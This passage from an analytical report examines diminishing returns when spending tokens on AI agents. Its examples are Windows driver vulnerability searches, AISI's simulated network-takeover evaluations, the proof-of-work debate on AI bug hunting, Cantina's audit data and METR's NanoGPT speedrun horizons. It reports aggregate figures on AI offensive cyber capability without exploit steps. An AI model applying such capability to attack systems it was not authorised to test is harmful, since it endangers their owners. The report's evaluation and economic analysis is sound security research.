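Sol's rise from 22 findings in the second million to 43 in the third is the most surprising result in the comparison, but it is based on one campaign per target. If each of the 65 findings had been equally likely to fall in either interval, a split this uneven would occur about 1% of the time (arithmetic). This figure overstates the evidence for a real rise, partly because Sol's curve is the most striking of seven, and a split this uneven is more likely to appear by chance in one of seven curves than in a single curve chosen beforehand. Findings also probably come in clusters, since an agent that has learned to build damaged disk images for one driver can use them to test many parts of it. If they came in clusters of three, chance alone would produce such a split about 13% of the time.

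A second experiment offers a partial check. Kim's team ran Sol again on all twelve targets with different disassemblers. Each disassembler has three sets of twelve campaigns. The first Ghidra set reuses the campaigns from the main comparison. The counts for every set stop at two million tokens.

| Disassembler | Mean findings, first million | Mean findings, second million |
|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | 46 | 24 |
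| IDA Pro | 46 | 39 |
| Binary Ninja | 41 | 46 |

With Ghidra, the drop in the second million looks repeatable. If the repeated judging left the original counts unchanged, the two new sets averaged about 44 findings in the first million and about 24 in the second, similar to the original 51 and 22. No other set reached the third million, so the recovery there has not been replicated.

However, Sol's results with the other two disassemblers make the recovery more plausible. Its yield fell only a little in the second million tokens with IDA Pro, and didn't fall with Binary Ninja. Sol can therefore make 40 or more new findings on these targets after spending a million tokens on each. On this evidence, the low count in its second million with Ghidra needs explaining as much as the high count in its third.

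Preparation may explain part of the pattern, since an agent that prepares early and reports its findings later will show rising returns for a while. With Binary Ninja, Sol read more functions per campaign than with Ghidra (1,079 compared with 812) and took longer to make its first finding, typically 276,000 tokens instead of 160,000. It was behind after the first million tokens but well ahead by the end of the second million. Kimi made more findings in its last million tokens than in its first two million. It typically took 931,000 tokens from first opening a function to reporting the flaw in it, while Sol, Opus, Grok and DeepSeek typically took between 127,000 and 228,000.

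The differences between disassemblers are uncertain. Two targets account for about two-thirds of the gain over Ghidra, and when Kim's team resampled the targets, the plausible range for each gain ran from a slight loss to nearly double. The totals of repeated sets were fairly stable, and the highest and lowest of three never differed by more than 21% of the mean. But stable totals are weak evidence that the interval counts are stable, because a batch of findings that arrives just after a checkpoint instead of just before it changes both interval counts but not the total.

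The rebound is somewhat more likely to be real than a fluke, but the evidence is too weak to base a budget on. Continuing the two other Ghidra sets to three million tokens would have tested it directly, at a cost of roughly $2,800 (calculated).

### More campaigns or more models

The counts so far include a flaw once for every model that found it, which overstates what a buyer gets from running several models. For the flaws that still crashed Windows after the September 2026 update, Kim and colleagues also merged the findings across all campaigns.

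Sol alone found 46 of these surviving defects for $4,318, or $94 each. The other six models together added 24 more for $21,705, or about $904 each. Most of that money was spent on the three expensive models. DeepSeek found 13 surviving defects for $208. Even if only two of them were missing from Sol's list, each new defect would have cost $104, slightly more than Sol's average.

In the disassembler experiment, ten more sets of twelve campaigns with Sol cost $27,500 and found 76 surviving defects that none of the seven models had found in the main comparison. That is about $362 per new defect, well below the average for adding the other six models, even though defects that any of the seven had already found didn't count as new. Two of the ten sets also ran with a deliberate handicap, one without the names that Microsoft publishes for parts of its code and the other without the disassembler.

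Returns still diminished across Sol's campaigns. The eleven sets, including the original, found an average of 29 surviving defects each and 125 distinct defects in total. Eleven times the spending therefore found a little over four times as many defects, which works out to an elasticity of about 0.6. Changing tools may have kept the elasticity higher than plain repetition would have. Of the 76 new defects, 58 turned up in only one set, which suggests that further campaigns would have found more.

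### Estimated bounties as a measure of value

Kim's team weight findings by Microsoft's maximum bounties: $500 for a crash, $2,000 for an information leak, $5,000 for remote takeover and $8,000 for higher privileges on the machine. At these values, the 248 findings total $661,000, or about $25 for every dollar spent on tokens.

That ratio greatly overstates the return. If each surviving defect in the main comparison counts only once, the same price list gives about $131,000 (arithmetic). Part of the difference comes from repeats between models, and most of the rest from Microsoft's repairs. By September, only 10 of the 64 findings in the two most valuable classes still caused a crash. An owner who had run the search in December 2025 would have gained more, since the repaired flaws were still open then. The estimates also assume the top award for a complete report, which raises them, but the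 judge's errors sometimes lower them. In a test against Microsoft's labels, every mistake classed a privilege flaw as an information leak, which is priced at a quarter as much.

*Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (Lee, Kim and Zhang, 2026) describes an earlier agent system that found 39 previously unknown Windows flaws and earned $203,000 in awards, which works out to about $5,200 per flaw. That is roughly twice the average estimate in DeepBinary. But the system started from chosen entry points and a chosen type of flaw, and 31 of the 39 flaws were in Windows services outside the kernel drivers. The figure is therefore a poor guide to what Microsoft would pay for an open-ended search that turns up mostly crashes and leaks.

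The bounty estimates cover whole campaigns rather than each million tokens, so the value of Sol's late findings is unknown. If the last 43 were mostly simple crashes, the marginal return in money fell even as the number of findings rose. Estimating a bounty for each finding and recording when it first appeared in the campaign would settle this.

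## The dispute over whether more tokens always find more flaws

The Windows searches stopped at 3 million output tokens, when GPT-6 Sol was still making findings and Grok 4.7 had almost stopped. Programmers were already arguing in April 2026 about what models could find with much larger budgets. The argument started with results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had let models use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. That total includes everything the model reads, so it isn't directly comparable with the Windows budgets.

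### Progress on a simulated network

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a simulated company network that an agent must complete 32 steps to take over fully. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and all 32 in 3 of its 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Models were still making progress as the budget approached 100 million tokens, and AISI expected Mythos Preview to do better with more tokens.

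An earlier paper on the same network, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, reports that progress rose with the logarithm of the number of tokens. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the number of completed steps by up to 59%. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps at 10 million tokens and, in the later results, 16 at 100 million, so the last 90 million tokens added about six steps. Each step took about 1 million tokens at first and about 15 million afterwards. The two averages imply an elasticity of steps to tokens of about 0.2. Returns therefore diminished steeply, although the curve had no plateau.

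A chart with a logarithmic axis can hide this, because such a curve looks like a straight line. The term "diminishing returns" can also mislead, because McFadyen and colleagues use it only for curves that gain less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, which is about a third of a step here. By that standard, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The two that had levelled off were Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, and a newer version of Mythos Preview. Sonnet 4.5 was probably stuck, while Mythos Preview probably had little left to gain. The newer version finished the network in 6 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, and an attempt that has completed all 32 steps can't make further progress.

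Progress on one fixed task also differs from a count of discoveries. AISI built the network, so it knew that a route existed. Every complete attempt covers the same 32 steps, so ten attempts can yield at most 32 distinct findings, however many tokens they use. The curve measures how far a single attempt gets. A model could finish the task every time and still find nothing new in a well-audited program.

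AISI does extend the result to discovery. In an account of testing its own systems with several models, it writes that its scaling research indicates larger budgets could yield more findings. This is reasonable to expect, but the simulated network gives no estimate of how many.

Results on many separate tasks are closer to a count of flaws. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the testing company Irregular, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. About 8% of AISI's tasks needed more than 10 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests a reason for the steady gains. Across 78 security tasks and 211 software tasks, the tokens an agent needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task took millions, and a week-long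 task took billions. A larger budget therefore lets the agent complete longer tasks. If a benchmark contains about as many tasks in each doubling of length, success rises with the logarithm of the budget, much as fuzzing finds the same number of bugs with each doubling of machines. The shape of the curve then depends partly on which tasks the evaluators chose.

These results also complicate the detection-probability model, because the probability depends on how long a run may last. No model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens, so ten attempts of 10 million tokens each would very probably all fail. But longer attempts can also waste tokens. AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. Since failed attempts use their whole budget, the model would need about 40 million tokens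 per success with short attempts and at least 117 million with long ones. Irregular recommends plotting the cost per success at several budgets. This cost typically falls at first and then rises, because the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong.

### The proof-of-work argument

The day after AISI published its evaluation, Drew Breunig (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, compared security to proof of work, a system some cryptocurrencies use. Computers make guesses until one satisfies a mathematical condition, so whoever does the most computing wins most often. "You don't get points for being clever," Breunig writes. "You win by paying more." He argues that if Mythos keeps finding flaws for as long as someone keeps paying, a defender must spend more tokens finding them than attackers will.

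He expects software companies to add a final "hardening" phase, in which agents look for flaws until the budget runs out. He also thinks widely used open-source code will be safer than private rewrites of it, because many companies can pay to search the same code. Willison (2026) similarly concluded from the essay that there is a strong economic incentive to spend as much as possible on security reviews.

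Breunig's argument is conditional, and he allows that models might reach a point of diminishing security returns. But he writes that none of the models given a 100-million-token budget showed signs of diminishing returns. AISI had said only that the models kept making progress, and the step counts for Opus 4.6 show how different the two claims are.

His price also looks too high. He puts an attempt with Mythos at $12,500, which is $125 per million tokens. On AISI's shorter tasks, with other models, the most expensive run cost less than $60 under a limit of 50 million tokens, or roughly $1 per million if it used them all. Mythos may well cost much more per token. But most of an agent's tokens are usually text that it rereads at each step, and AI companies charge far less for that than for new text. A flat rate of $125 doesn't account for this discount.

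### Antirez's reply

Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and blogs as antirez, replied that proof of work is the wrong analogy. With enough guesses, a computer is certain to find a number that satisfies the condition, but a model is not certain to find a bug however many times it runs. Repeated runs take different paths through the code, but the meaningful paths eventually run out. After that, the limit is the model's intelligence rather than the number of runs.

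His example is a flaw that Mythos found in the operating system OpenBSD. It arises only when several conditions combine, at least one of which is harmless by itself. He tried weaker models on it and says they point to individual conditions that resemble familiar kinds of bugs, without understanding how the conditions combine. He adds that somewhat stronger models are less likely to report anything, because they make fewer things up but still don't understand the flaw. He concludes that better models, and earlier access to them, will matter more than computing power.

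Early access may not last long. According to Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, AISI found that by July four publicly released closed models had finished The Last Ones, and that Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, had finished it in one of ten attempts.

### Testing both arguments

The detection-probability model can represent both arguments. Suppose a defender makes $n$ runs and fixes everything they find, and an attacker then makes $m$ runs with the same agent. The attacker finds flaw $k$ only if all the defender's runs missed it and at least one of the attacker's runs detects it. Summed over all flaws, the expected number is

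$$\sum_k (1-p_k)^n\left[1-(1-p_k)^m\right]=D(n+m)-D(n).$$

For the program with 10 easy findings and 100 rare ones, this gives:

| Defender's runs | Attacker's runs | Flaws the attacker finds, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 23 |
| 300 | 30 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.004 |

Outspending the attacker doesn't guarantee security, and a defender can be secure without doing so. A defender who spends ten times as much can still leave the attacker a 72% chance of finding at least one flaw. When both sides make 1,000 runs, the attacker almost certainly finds nothing, because the defender has already found the flaws. The defender's absolute spending matters more than how it compares with the attacker's, because a program has finitely many flaws. In proof of work, the comparison always matters, because a successful guess doesn't reduce the number of future successes available.

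Breunig also says that the market value of an exploit sets the cost of security, and this part of his argument is stronger. An attacker who wants a profit stops when the next flaw costs more to find than it is worth. If a run costs $100 and a flaw is worth $1,000 to an attacker, the defender in the example needs about 229 runs, or $22,900, to raise the cost of finding the next flaw above $1,000. This figure doesn't depend on how rich the attacker is, though an attacker with motives other than profit might continue anyway.

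His point about open source also fits the model. If ten companies each make ten runs on their own private version of a program, and each version contains the same 110 flaws, each company finds about 20. If they pool their 100 runs on one shared version, they find about 73.

Antirez's objection applies to flaws that a given model has no chance of detecting. Suppose there is one more flaw that the defender's model can never detect, but a better model detects in 5% of runs. An attacker with the better model has a 79% chance of finding it in 30 runs, and the defender can't find it first by paying for more runs of its own model.

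Showing that a particular probability is exactly zero is much harder. A language model chooses its words partly at random, and if every possible text has some chance of appearing, unlimited sampling will eventually produce any report. Antirez's claim that a weaker model would never find the flaw, even with infinite tokens, is therefore probably wrong if taken literally. In practice, a chance of one in a billion is as good as zero, but probabilities that are small without being negligible are hard to rule out. If $n$ runs have all missed a flaw, its detection probability could still be as high as about $3/n$ at the usual 95% confidence. After a hundred misses, the probability could still be 3%, in which case a few hundred more runs would probably find the flaw. Antirez doesn't say how many runs he made.

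A better model and more runs can complement each other, because even a strong model may need to scan the same code many times. *Given enough inference all bugs all shallow*, by the security vendor Corgea, cites Anthropic's OpenBSD search with Mythos as an example of this repeated scanning.

The software around the model can also have a large effect on results. In *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro the same ten bug-finding tasks in three agent programs. OpenCode succeeded on all ten for $8.58, EnIGMA on five for $21.06, and Cybench on five for $49.34. The two less successful programs simply cut off old history, which may have made the model repeat its analysis. Each combination was run only once per task, but the gap is large. Comparing spending across different agents is also a poor way to measure marginal returns, because high costs can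 result from failure when an agent keeps spending until it gives up or reaches its time limit.

### Repeated sampling and the hardest problems

Before the dispute, researchers had studied the value of repeated attempts mostly on lists of problems with known answers. The usual measure is pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, which is $1-(1-p)^k$ if each attempt succeeds with probability $p$. The average of pass@$k$ over a list of problems is called coverage, and it is the expected share of the list that $k$ attempts solve. Coverage therefore equals the expected number of distinct findings divided by the length of the list.

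Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, took up to 10,000 samples per problem from models that newer ones have since overtaken. Gemma-2B's coverage of a set of programming-contest problems rose from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. That is about 355 times as many problems solved, an elasticity of about 0.64. Every Pythia model scored zero on the same contest problems even after 10,000 samples, although Pythia-160M's coverage of a set of mathematics problems rose from 0.27% to 57%. More attempts therefore made a very weak model useful on one task and did nothing on another, as we would expect from antirez's argument.

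The same paper's results show that each additional problem a cheap model solved cost more as attempts were repeated. On 300 reported problems in real software, one attempt per problem with DeepSeek-Coder-V2 cost about $2 and solved 15.9%. Five attempts cost $10.80 and solved 29.6%, more than a single attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 26.7% for $51. With 250 attempts, DeepSeek solved 56%, but at the same price per attempt the total would have been $540. Calculated from these figures, the extra problems cost about $0.21 each between one and five attempts, and would have cost about $6.70 each between five and 250. The second figure is about ten times Claude's average of $0.64 per solved problem.

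All these gains require a reliable way to recognize a correct answer. Automatic tests did this for the software problems. For mathematics word problems, Brown and colleagues tried taking a majority vote or using a second model to choose. With Llama 3 8B, going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the share for which the selection methods chose a correct answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

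Coverage in these experiments often followed a curve of the form $\exp(ak^b)$, with $a$ and $b$ negative. The curve gets its shape from the nearly impossible problems, as Schaeffer and colleagues showed. After $k$ attempts, the problems still unsolved are mostly those with $p$ below about $1/k$. If the density of problems near zero is $Cp^{b-1}$, now with $b$ positive, the share of such problems is proportional to $k^{-b}$. The full calculation gives

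$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,C p^{b-1}\,dp \approx C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}$$

for the unsolved share when $k$ is large, where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, a constant factor here. If difficulties are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then $b=1$ and twice the attempts halve the unsolved share. If $b=0.3$, halving it takes ten times the attempts.

On any given problem, more recent models often succeed nearly every time or hardly ever. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) ran 16 models five times on 99 coding problems and fitted a beta distribution to the success rates. Both of its parameters were far below 1, so most success rates lie close to 0 or 1. With both parameters at 0.1, for example, one attempt solves 50% of the problems on average and ten attempts solve 62%. If every problem had a 50% success rate, ten attempts would solve 99.9%.

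Forecasts of what a much larger budget would achieve depend on the problems with the lowest success rates, which are the hardest to measure. A thousand attempts can't distinguish a success rate of one in a million from zero. To get around this, Schaeffer's team fitted a distribution to all the success rates and used its shape near zero. On artificial data, this method estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the error of fitting the curve directly. But *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a case in which that kind of fit gave too much weight to the hardest problems. Extrapolation can therefore underestimate as well as overestimate what a larger budget would achieve.

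### Fifty flaws, fifty models, ten runs

*Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, had 50 language models scan for each of 50 publicly known vulnerabilities ten times, for a total of 25,000 trials. The number of detections in ten runs varied more than it would if each run were a coin toss with the predicted probability, a pattern called overdispersion.

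The study describes this with a beta-binomial model. A model's abilities and a flaw's difficulty determine an average detection probability $\mu$, but the actual probability for that pair varies around it. The parameter $\kappa$ controls the spread, and a smaller $\kappa$ means more variation. In the usual form of this model, the chance that $n$ runs all miss a flaw is

$$\prod_{j=0}^{n-1}\frac{(1-\mu)\kappa+j}{\kappa+j}.$$

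At the estimated $\kappa$ of about 6.8, ten runs miss a flaw 25% of the time when the average detection probability is 20%, compared with 11% if the runs were independent. When the average is 50%, they miss it 1.8% of the time instead of 0.1%. A buyer who predicts the value of repetition from average success rates will therefore overestimate it.

Counts can be overdispersed even when the runs are independent and each model has a fixed probability of detecting each flaw. This happens if those probabilities differ from what general ability and difficulty predict. For example, one model may happen to be bad at finding one particular flaw. *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models below the frontier can rediscover flaws that AI systems found, provides evidence of overdispersion. Statistical models that allowed for it predicted the benchmark's results much better than those that didn't.

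If a model misses flaws that other models catch, running a second model may find more new flaws than running the first one again. The ICML study set a target of at least an 80% chance of finding at least 45 of the 50 flaws. The model with the best single run was expected to find 26.7 flaws in that run, and reaching the target by repeated scanning cost $41. A group of cheap models reached it for less than $1. If the strong model had the same 53% chance of detecting every flaw, four runs would have been enough (arithmetic). The last few detections are expensive because some flaws are harder to find than others.

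This is strong evidence for a mix of cheap models on this list, but the list favours repetition. The researchers deliberately kept only flaws that models detected on some runs and missed on others. This excluded flaws that no tested model could find, which are the ones antirez had in mind, and flaws that a strong model finds every time. The result supports repeated scanning for flaws that models can find, but it doesn't show how many they can't. If the cheap models also raise more false alarms, checking those alarms could easily cost more than the $40 saved.

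*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), from the security company Snyk, illustrates that risk. Snyk ran each model configuration five times on the same tasks and compared the reports with the findings of its own scanner. Of the 158 findings that matched the scanner's, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 that didn't match, 80 appeared only once and 22 appeared every time. By the Good–Turing estimate, a sixth run of every configuration would add about 16 new unmatched reports but no more than five new matched ones. Some of the unmatched reports may be real flaws that Snyk's scanner misses, and Snyk has an interest in making its scanner look dependable. Its matching rule, which requires the same file, line and type of flaw, may also have counted some repeats as separate findings. Still, most of the new reports from another run would need checking.

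### Cantina's production runs

The largest set of figures on open-ended searches comes from Cantina, a company that sells such searches. Its *What we learned hunting for bugs in over 1500 codebases with AI* summarizes 1,610 production runs of its bug-finding agent, Apex. According to Cantina, doubling the computing budget produces about 40% more findings, an elasticity of about 0.49. At that rate, if the first $1,000 buys 100 findings, the next $1,000 buys about 40, so each additional finding costs about 2.5 times as much as each of the first 100.

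Cantina's fitted exponent is 0.54, which implies that doubling the budget yields 45% more findings, and that each added finding takes on average 2.2 times as much budget as the earlier ones. Program size could distort comparisons between runs, because larger programs may both contain more bugs and receive larger budgets. But Cantina also fitted a curve within each of 1,033 runs, and the median exponent was 0.53. Elsewhere the company tells buyers that a run with half the budget returns about half the findings, which would mean constant returns, but its own curve implies about 70%.

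The post also describes the curve as universal, although the audits did not all have the same shape. Among long audits, 24% had a clear ceiling and 74% were still following a power law when they stopped. For the ones with a ceiling, Cantina uses the curve $t/(1+t)$, where $t$ is computing spent as a multiple of what it took to reach half the ceiling:

| Computing spent, $t$ | Share of the ceiling reached | Elasticity at that point |
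|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.25 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.10 |
| 19 | 95% | 0.05 |

Apex stops automatically at an estimated 95% of the ceiling. On this curve, going from 90% to 95% more than doubles the cost and yields less than 6% more findings. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious the late findings are. Cantina reports that the mix of severities stays roughly the same throughout an audit, although the share of high-severity findings falls from 34% in the first tenth to 23% in the last.

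Cantina acknowledges that a ceiling can mean either that the program has few bugs left or that Apex can't find the rest. A better model would help only in the second case. Cantina's comparison of Apex with human auditors provides a partial check. On eight programs, Apex found all 41 critical and high-severity bugs that people had confirmed, and 45 of 54 medium ones. Apex evidently finds most of what human auditors find, but the comparison leaves out any bugs that both missed.

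The main weakness of the figures is how duplicates are handled. Cantina counts a finding as "validated" if it passes an automated checking stage, but doesn't describe a rule for deciding when two findings are the same. If a quarter of the 40 added findings in the example were repeats, only 30 would be new. The elasticity would drop to about 0.38, and each new finding would cost 3.3 times as much as one in the first batch. Three identical runs on one program produced counts that varied by only 5% to 6%, which Cantina calls near-deterministic. But runs can produce similar counts with different findings. The Luna runs in PROBE were similar in size but shared only 57% of their findings.

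## Paying agents and people to speed up a training run

When agents search for software flaws, someone has to decide which reports are repeats. This is mostly unnecessary when the goal is to improve a number, such as the time it takes to train a model, because making the same change to the code twice gains nothing the second time. People work on such problems too, so one can ask at what budget an agent stops being a better buy than a person.

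### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. A robot picks cheaply but reaches only the lower branches, while a person picks more slowly but can reach every branch. If all the apples together count as 1, the share still on the tree is

$$\lambda e^{-r_Hx_H-r_Ax_A}+(1-\lambda)e^{-r_Hx_H}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of improvements within the agent's reach, $x_A$ and $x_H$ are the amounts spent on the agent and on people, and $r_A$ and $r_H$ are the rates at which each finds the remaining improvements within its reach. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick. In terms of the detection-probability model, the agent has the same chance of finding every low apple and no chance of finding a high one.

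Take $\lambda=0.5$, $r_A=4$ and $r_H=1$, so that the agent picks low apples four times as fast as a person for the same money. The rest is arithmetic:

| Total spending | Gain from the agent alone | Gain from a person alone | Gain from the best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.333 | 0.240 | 0.333 |
| 0.61 | 0.456 | 0.456 | 0.523 |
| 1 | 0.491 | 0.632 | 0.677 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.865 | 0.881 |

The first unit of spending on the agent yields 0.491 of all possible improvements, and the second yields 0.009. For a person, the figures are 0.632 and 0.233. A second agent run adds little because it searches the same half of the possible improvements, and the first run has already found 98% of that half. This is true whether the second run starts afresh and repeats the same changes or continues from the improved code.

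The best plan is to pay the agent until its marginal return falls to that of a person, which happens at

$$\bar x_A=\frac{1}{r_A}\ln\frac{\lambda(r_A-r_H)}{(1-\lambda)\,r_H}=\frac{\ln 3}{4}\approx 0.27.$$

All further money goes to people. The curves of total gain cross at a larger budget, about 0.61 units. METR, the non-profit where Cunningham and Shetty work, measures what AI agents can do and calls this crossing point the expenditure horizon. *Metrics of Agent Ability* (METR, 2026) defines it as the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as people with the same budget.

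A buyer who pays the agent up to the horizon saves nothing, because people would have achieved the same gain for the same money. The saving is largest at the switch from the agent to people. By then the buyer has paid 0.275 units for work that would have cost 0.405 units from a person, a saving of 0.13. People then continue at their usual rate, so the saving stays at 0.13 however large the budget is.

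Reach affects the horizon much more than speed does. If the agent in the example picked twice as fast ($r_A=8$), the horizon would rise only from 0.61 to 0.69. If it could reach three-quarters of the tree instead of half, the horizon would rise to 1.37.

The horizon also depends on who did the earlier work. People thin out the low and high apples equally, so their work leaves the horizon unchanged. But an agent removes only low apples, and once it has spent 0.27 units, a fresh run of the same agent has a horizon of zero.

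Many economic models of AI research assume that AI permanently speeds up progress. In this model, each new generation of agents makes the discoveries that have just come within its reach, and progress then returns to the human pace. The mathematician Terence Tao has similarly described AI as solving the easiest open problems.

Cunningham and Shetty list several simplifications in their model. It covers agents that replace people, not agents that help people work faster. It assumes that progress depends only on thinking, although experiments may be the constraint. One discovery doesn't help anyone make the next, and a human discovery never opens up new ones for the agent. They also treat the model as a simplified version of a search in which the value of one change can depend on the others.

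Assuming a sharp limit to the agent's reach is another simplification. In the repeated repository audits, Paina's team found that detection probabilities varied widely, and a model with equal probabilities failed badly. If some low apples are much harder to find than others, a second run adds more than 0.009, and the agent's curve flattens more gradually.

Early evidence for the crossing came from *RE-Bench* (2024), in which Wijk, Lin and colleagues gave seven research-engineering tasks to agents and 61 human experts. With a total of two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 they scored twice as high as the agents. The 32 hours were split into several separate attempts, of which only the best counted, so people gained more from repeated attempts than agents did. The agents used models from 2024,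 which newer ones have long overtaken, and the study compared agents and people by hours rather than money.

### What people charge for a 1% gain

To estimate a horizon in dollars, METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants must train a 124-million-parameter model on eight H100 chips until its prediction error on unseen text falls to a fixed level. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. Each record can be matched with an estimate of the effort behind it, which public counts of discoveries don't allow.

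Much of the early progress came from copying. In April, METR (2026) classified the first 77 records, which together made training 31 times faster. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented in the speedrun a factor of 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. METR therefore based its price on records from number 19 onwards.

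Two prolific contributors recalled that six of their records had taken 142 hours in total. Together, the six made training 9.8% faster, so each 1% took about 14 hours. One record took 5 hours for a 1.3% gain, and another took 16 hours for 0.3%.

METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 read the code changes and discussion behind each record and estimate the hours. The model's estimates came to 10 hours per 1%. For the six records in the interviews, its total was 37% too low, so METR multiplied all the estimates by 1.58, giving about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

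The true price is probably higher, because the estimate leaves out the research behind borrowed ideas and the work of people who tried but never set a record. One of the two contributors also estimated that he spent about 500 hours over the year on background thinking and conversations. That adds about 28 hours to each of his 18 records, more than the 24 hours an average record took according to the interviews. If other contributors spent similar time, the price would roughly double. Computing costs matter much less, since the same contributor spent about $3,000 on all 18 records, or roughly $170 each.

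### Whether ideas get harder to find

METR's straight line for people assumes that each further 1% costs the same, but economists usually expect research to get harder. Charles Jones (1995) proposed an equation that METR writes as

$$\frac{\dot A}{A}=R\,A^{-\beta}.$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, $\dot A/A$ is its growth rate, and $R$ is the research effort. The parameter $\beta$ sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If $\beta=0$, the same effort always produces the same percentage gain. If $\beta=1$, each doubling of $A$ doubles the effort needed for the next 1% gain.

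*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) is the best-known evidence. It estimates that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. Transistor counts doubled roughly 21 times over that period, so the number of researchers needed rose by about 15% with each doubling, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.2 (calculated from these figures).

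In the speedrun, the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, so $A$ doubled. The estimated labour needed for each 1% improvement stayed about the same, which means $2^\beta\approx1$ and $\beta\approx0$. METR calls this stability surprising and doubts that it would hold over a wider range.

The result is compatible with the history of computer chips. If $\beta$ were 0.2 in the speedrun, the price of a 1% improvement would have risen by only 15% during this one doubling, which is too little to detect with estimates this rough. Even a 50% rise, which would mean a $\beta$ of about 0.6, could probably go unnoticed. The evidence that the price stayed stable comes partly from contributors' impressions and partly from the language model's estimates, which matched reported hours poorly. For example, its estimate for one record that took 40 hours was 7.

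Leaving out hours that didn't produce a record could also hide a rise in the price. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the time stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025 before falling again. If people worked through those months without success, the price doesn't include their labour.

The price did rise over the whole speedrun, from about $200 per 1% before record 19, by METR's estimate, to twelve times that afterwards. Early contributors could use techniques that other researchers had already developed and published. METR estimates that an imported idea takes about two hours of work per 1%, and an invented one roughly eight times as long. The price of labour may therefore have risen mainly because ready-made ideas ran low, while the price of inventing new ones stayed about the same.

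### Six agent runs

METR then gave six models one run each, starting from record 78 (85.56 seconds). Each run had a budget of up to $10,000 over five days and continuous access to 32 H100 chips. The software prompted the agent to continue whenever it stopped early.

Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so counting only tokens would have underestimated the cost by a factor of three to ten. METR thinks the agents ran many wasteful experiments because they always had the chips available. The human contributors mostly worked on a single chip, and one said ideas limited progress more than computing did.

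When METR repeated the measurements, it found that Claude Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. Four of the six models had horizons between $600 and $3,300, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had made no progress. Opus 4.8 had the highest horizon, and its $3,300 would pay for 22 hours of human work at $150 an hour. In their apple-picking note, Cunningham and Shetty had loosely estimated agents' contribution to such problems, once at about a week of professional work and once at about a month.

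The horizon depends heavily on the human price, so METR recalculated it with a lower and a higher one. The agent's gain at its horizon must equal the budget divided by the human price per 1%, so each horizon also gives a point on the agent's curve. The gains in this table are calculated in that way:

| Human price of 1% | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: gain at that point | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: gain at that point |
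|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

GPT-5.5 made almost all of its gain with the first $2,300. The next $7,100 added about 0.02 percentage points. Opus 4.8's last horizon is beyond the $10,000 limit, so the result there relies on the assumption that the agent would have found nothing more with extra money.

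Cutting the assumed price of human work from $2,500 to $1,000 per 1% gain reduces Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 27. Between $120 and $3,300 of spending, Opus 4.8's gains cost about $2,650 per 1%, close to what METR assumes for people. In its discussion of the metric, METR warns that when the curves for the agent and for people have such similar slopes, a small change in either moves their crossing point a long way.

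The apple-picking model fits Opus 4.8's three points well. If the most Opus 4.8 can gain is 1.44%, its gain at $3,300 determines its picking rate, and the apple-picking model then predicts a gain of 0.12% at $120, which matches the table. The same calculation for GPT-5.5 predicts about 0.22% at $160, but the actual gain is 0.16%. Three points per agent give only weak support for the theory, but they allow a rough estimate of what the agent is worth. The best plan would switch from Opus 4.8 to people after about $1,300 and save about $950, less than a third of the horizon.

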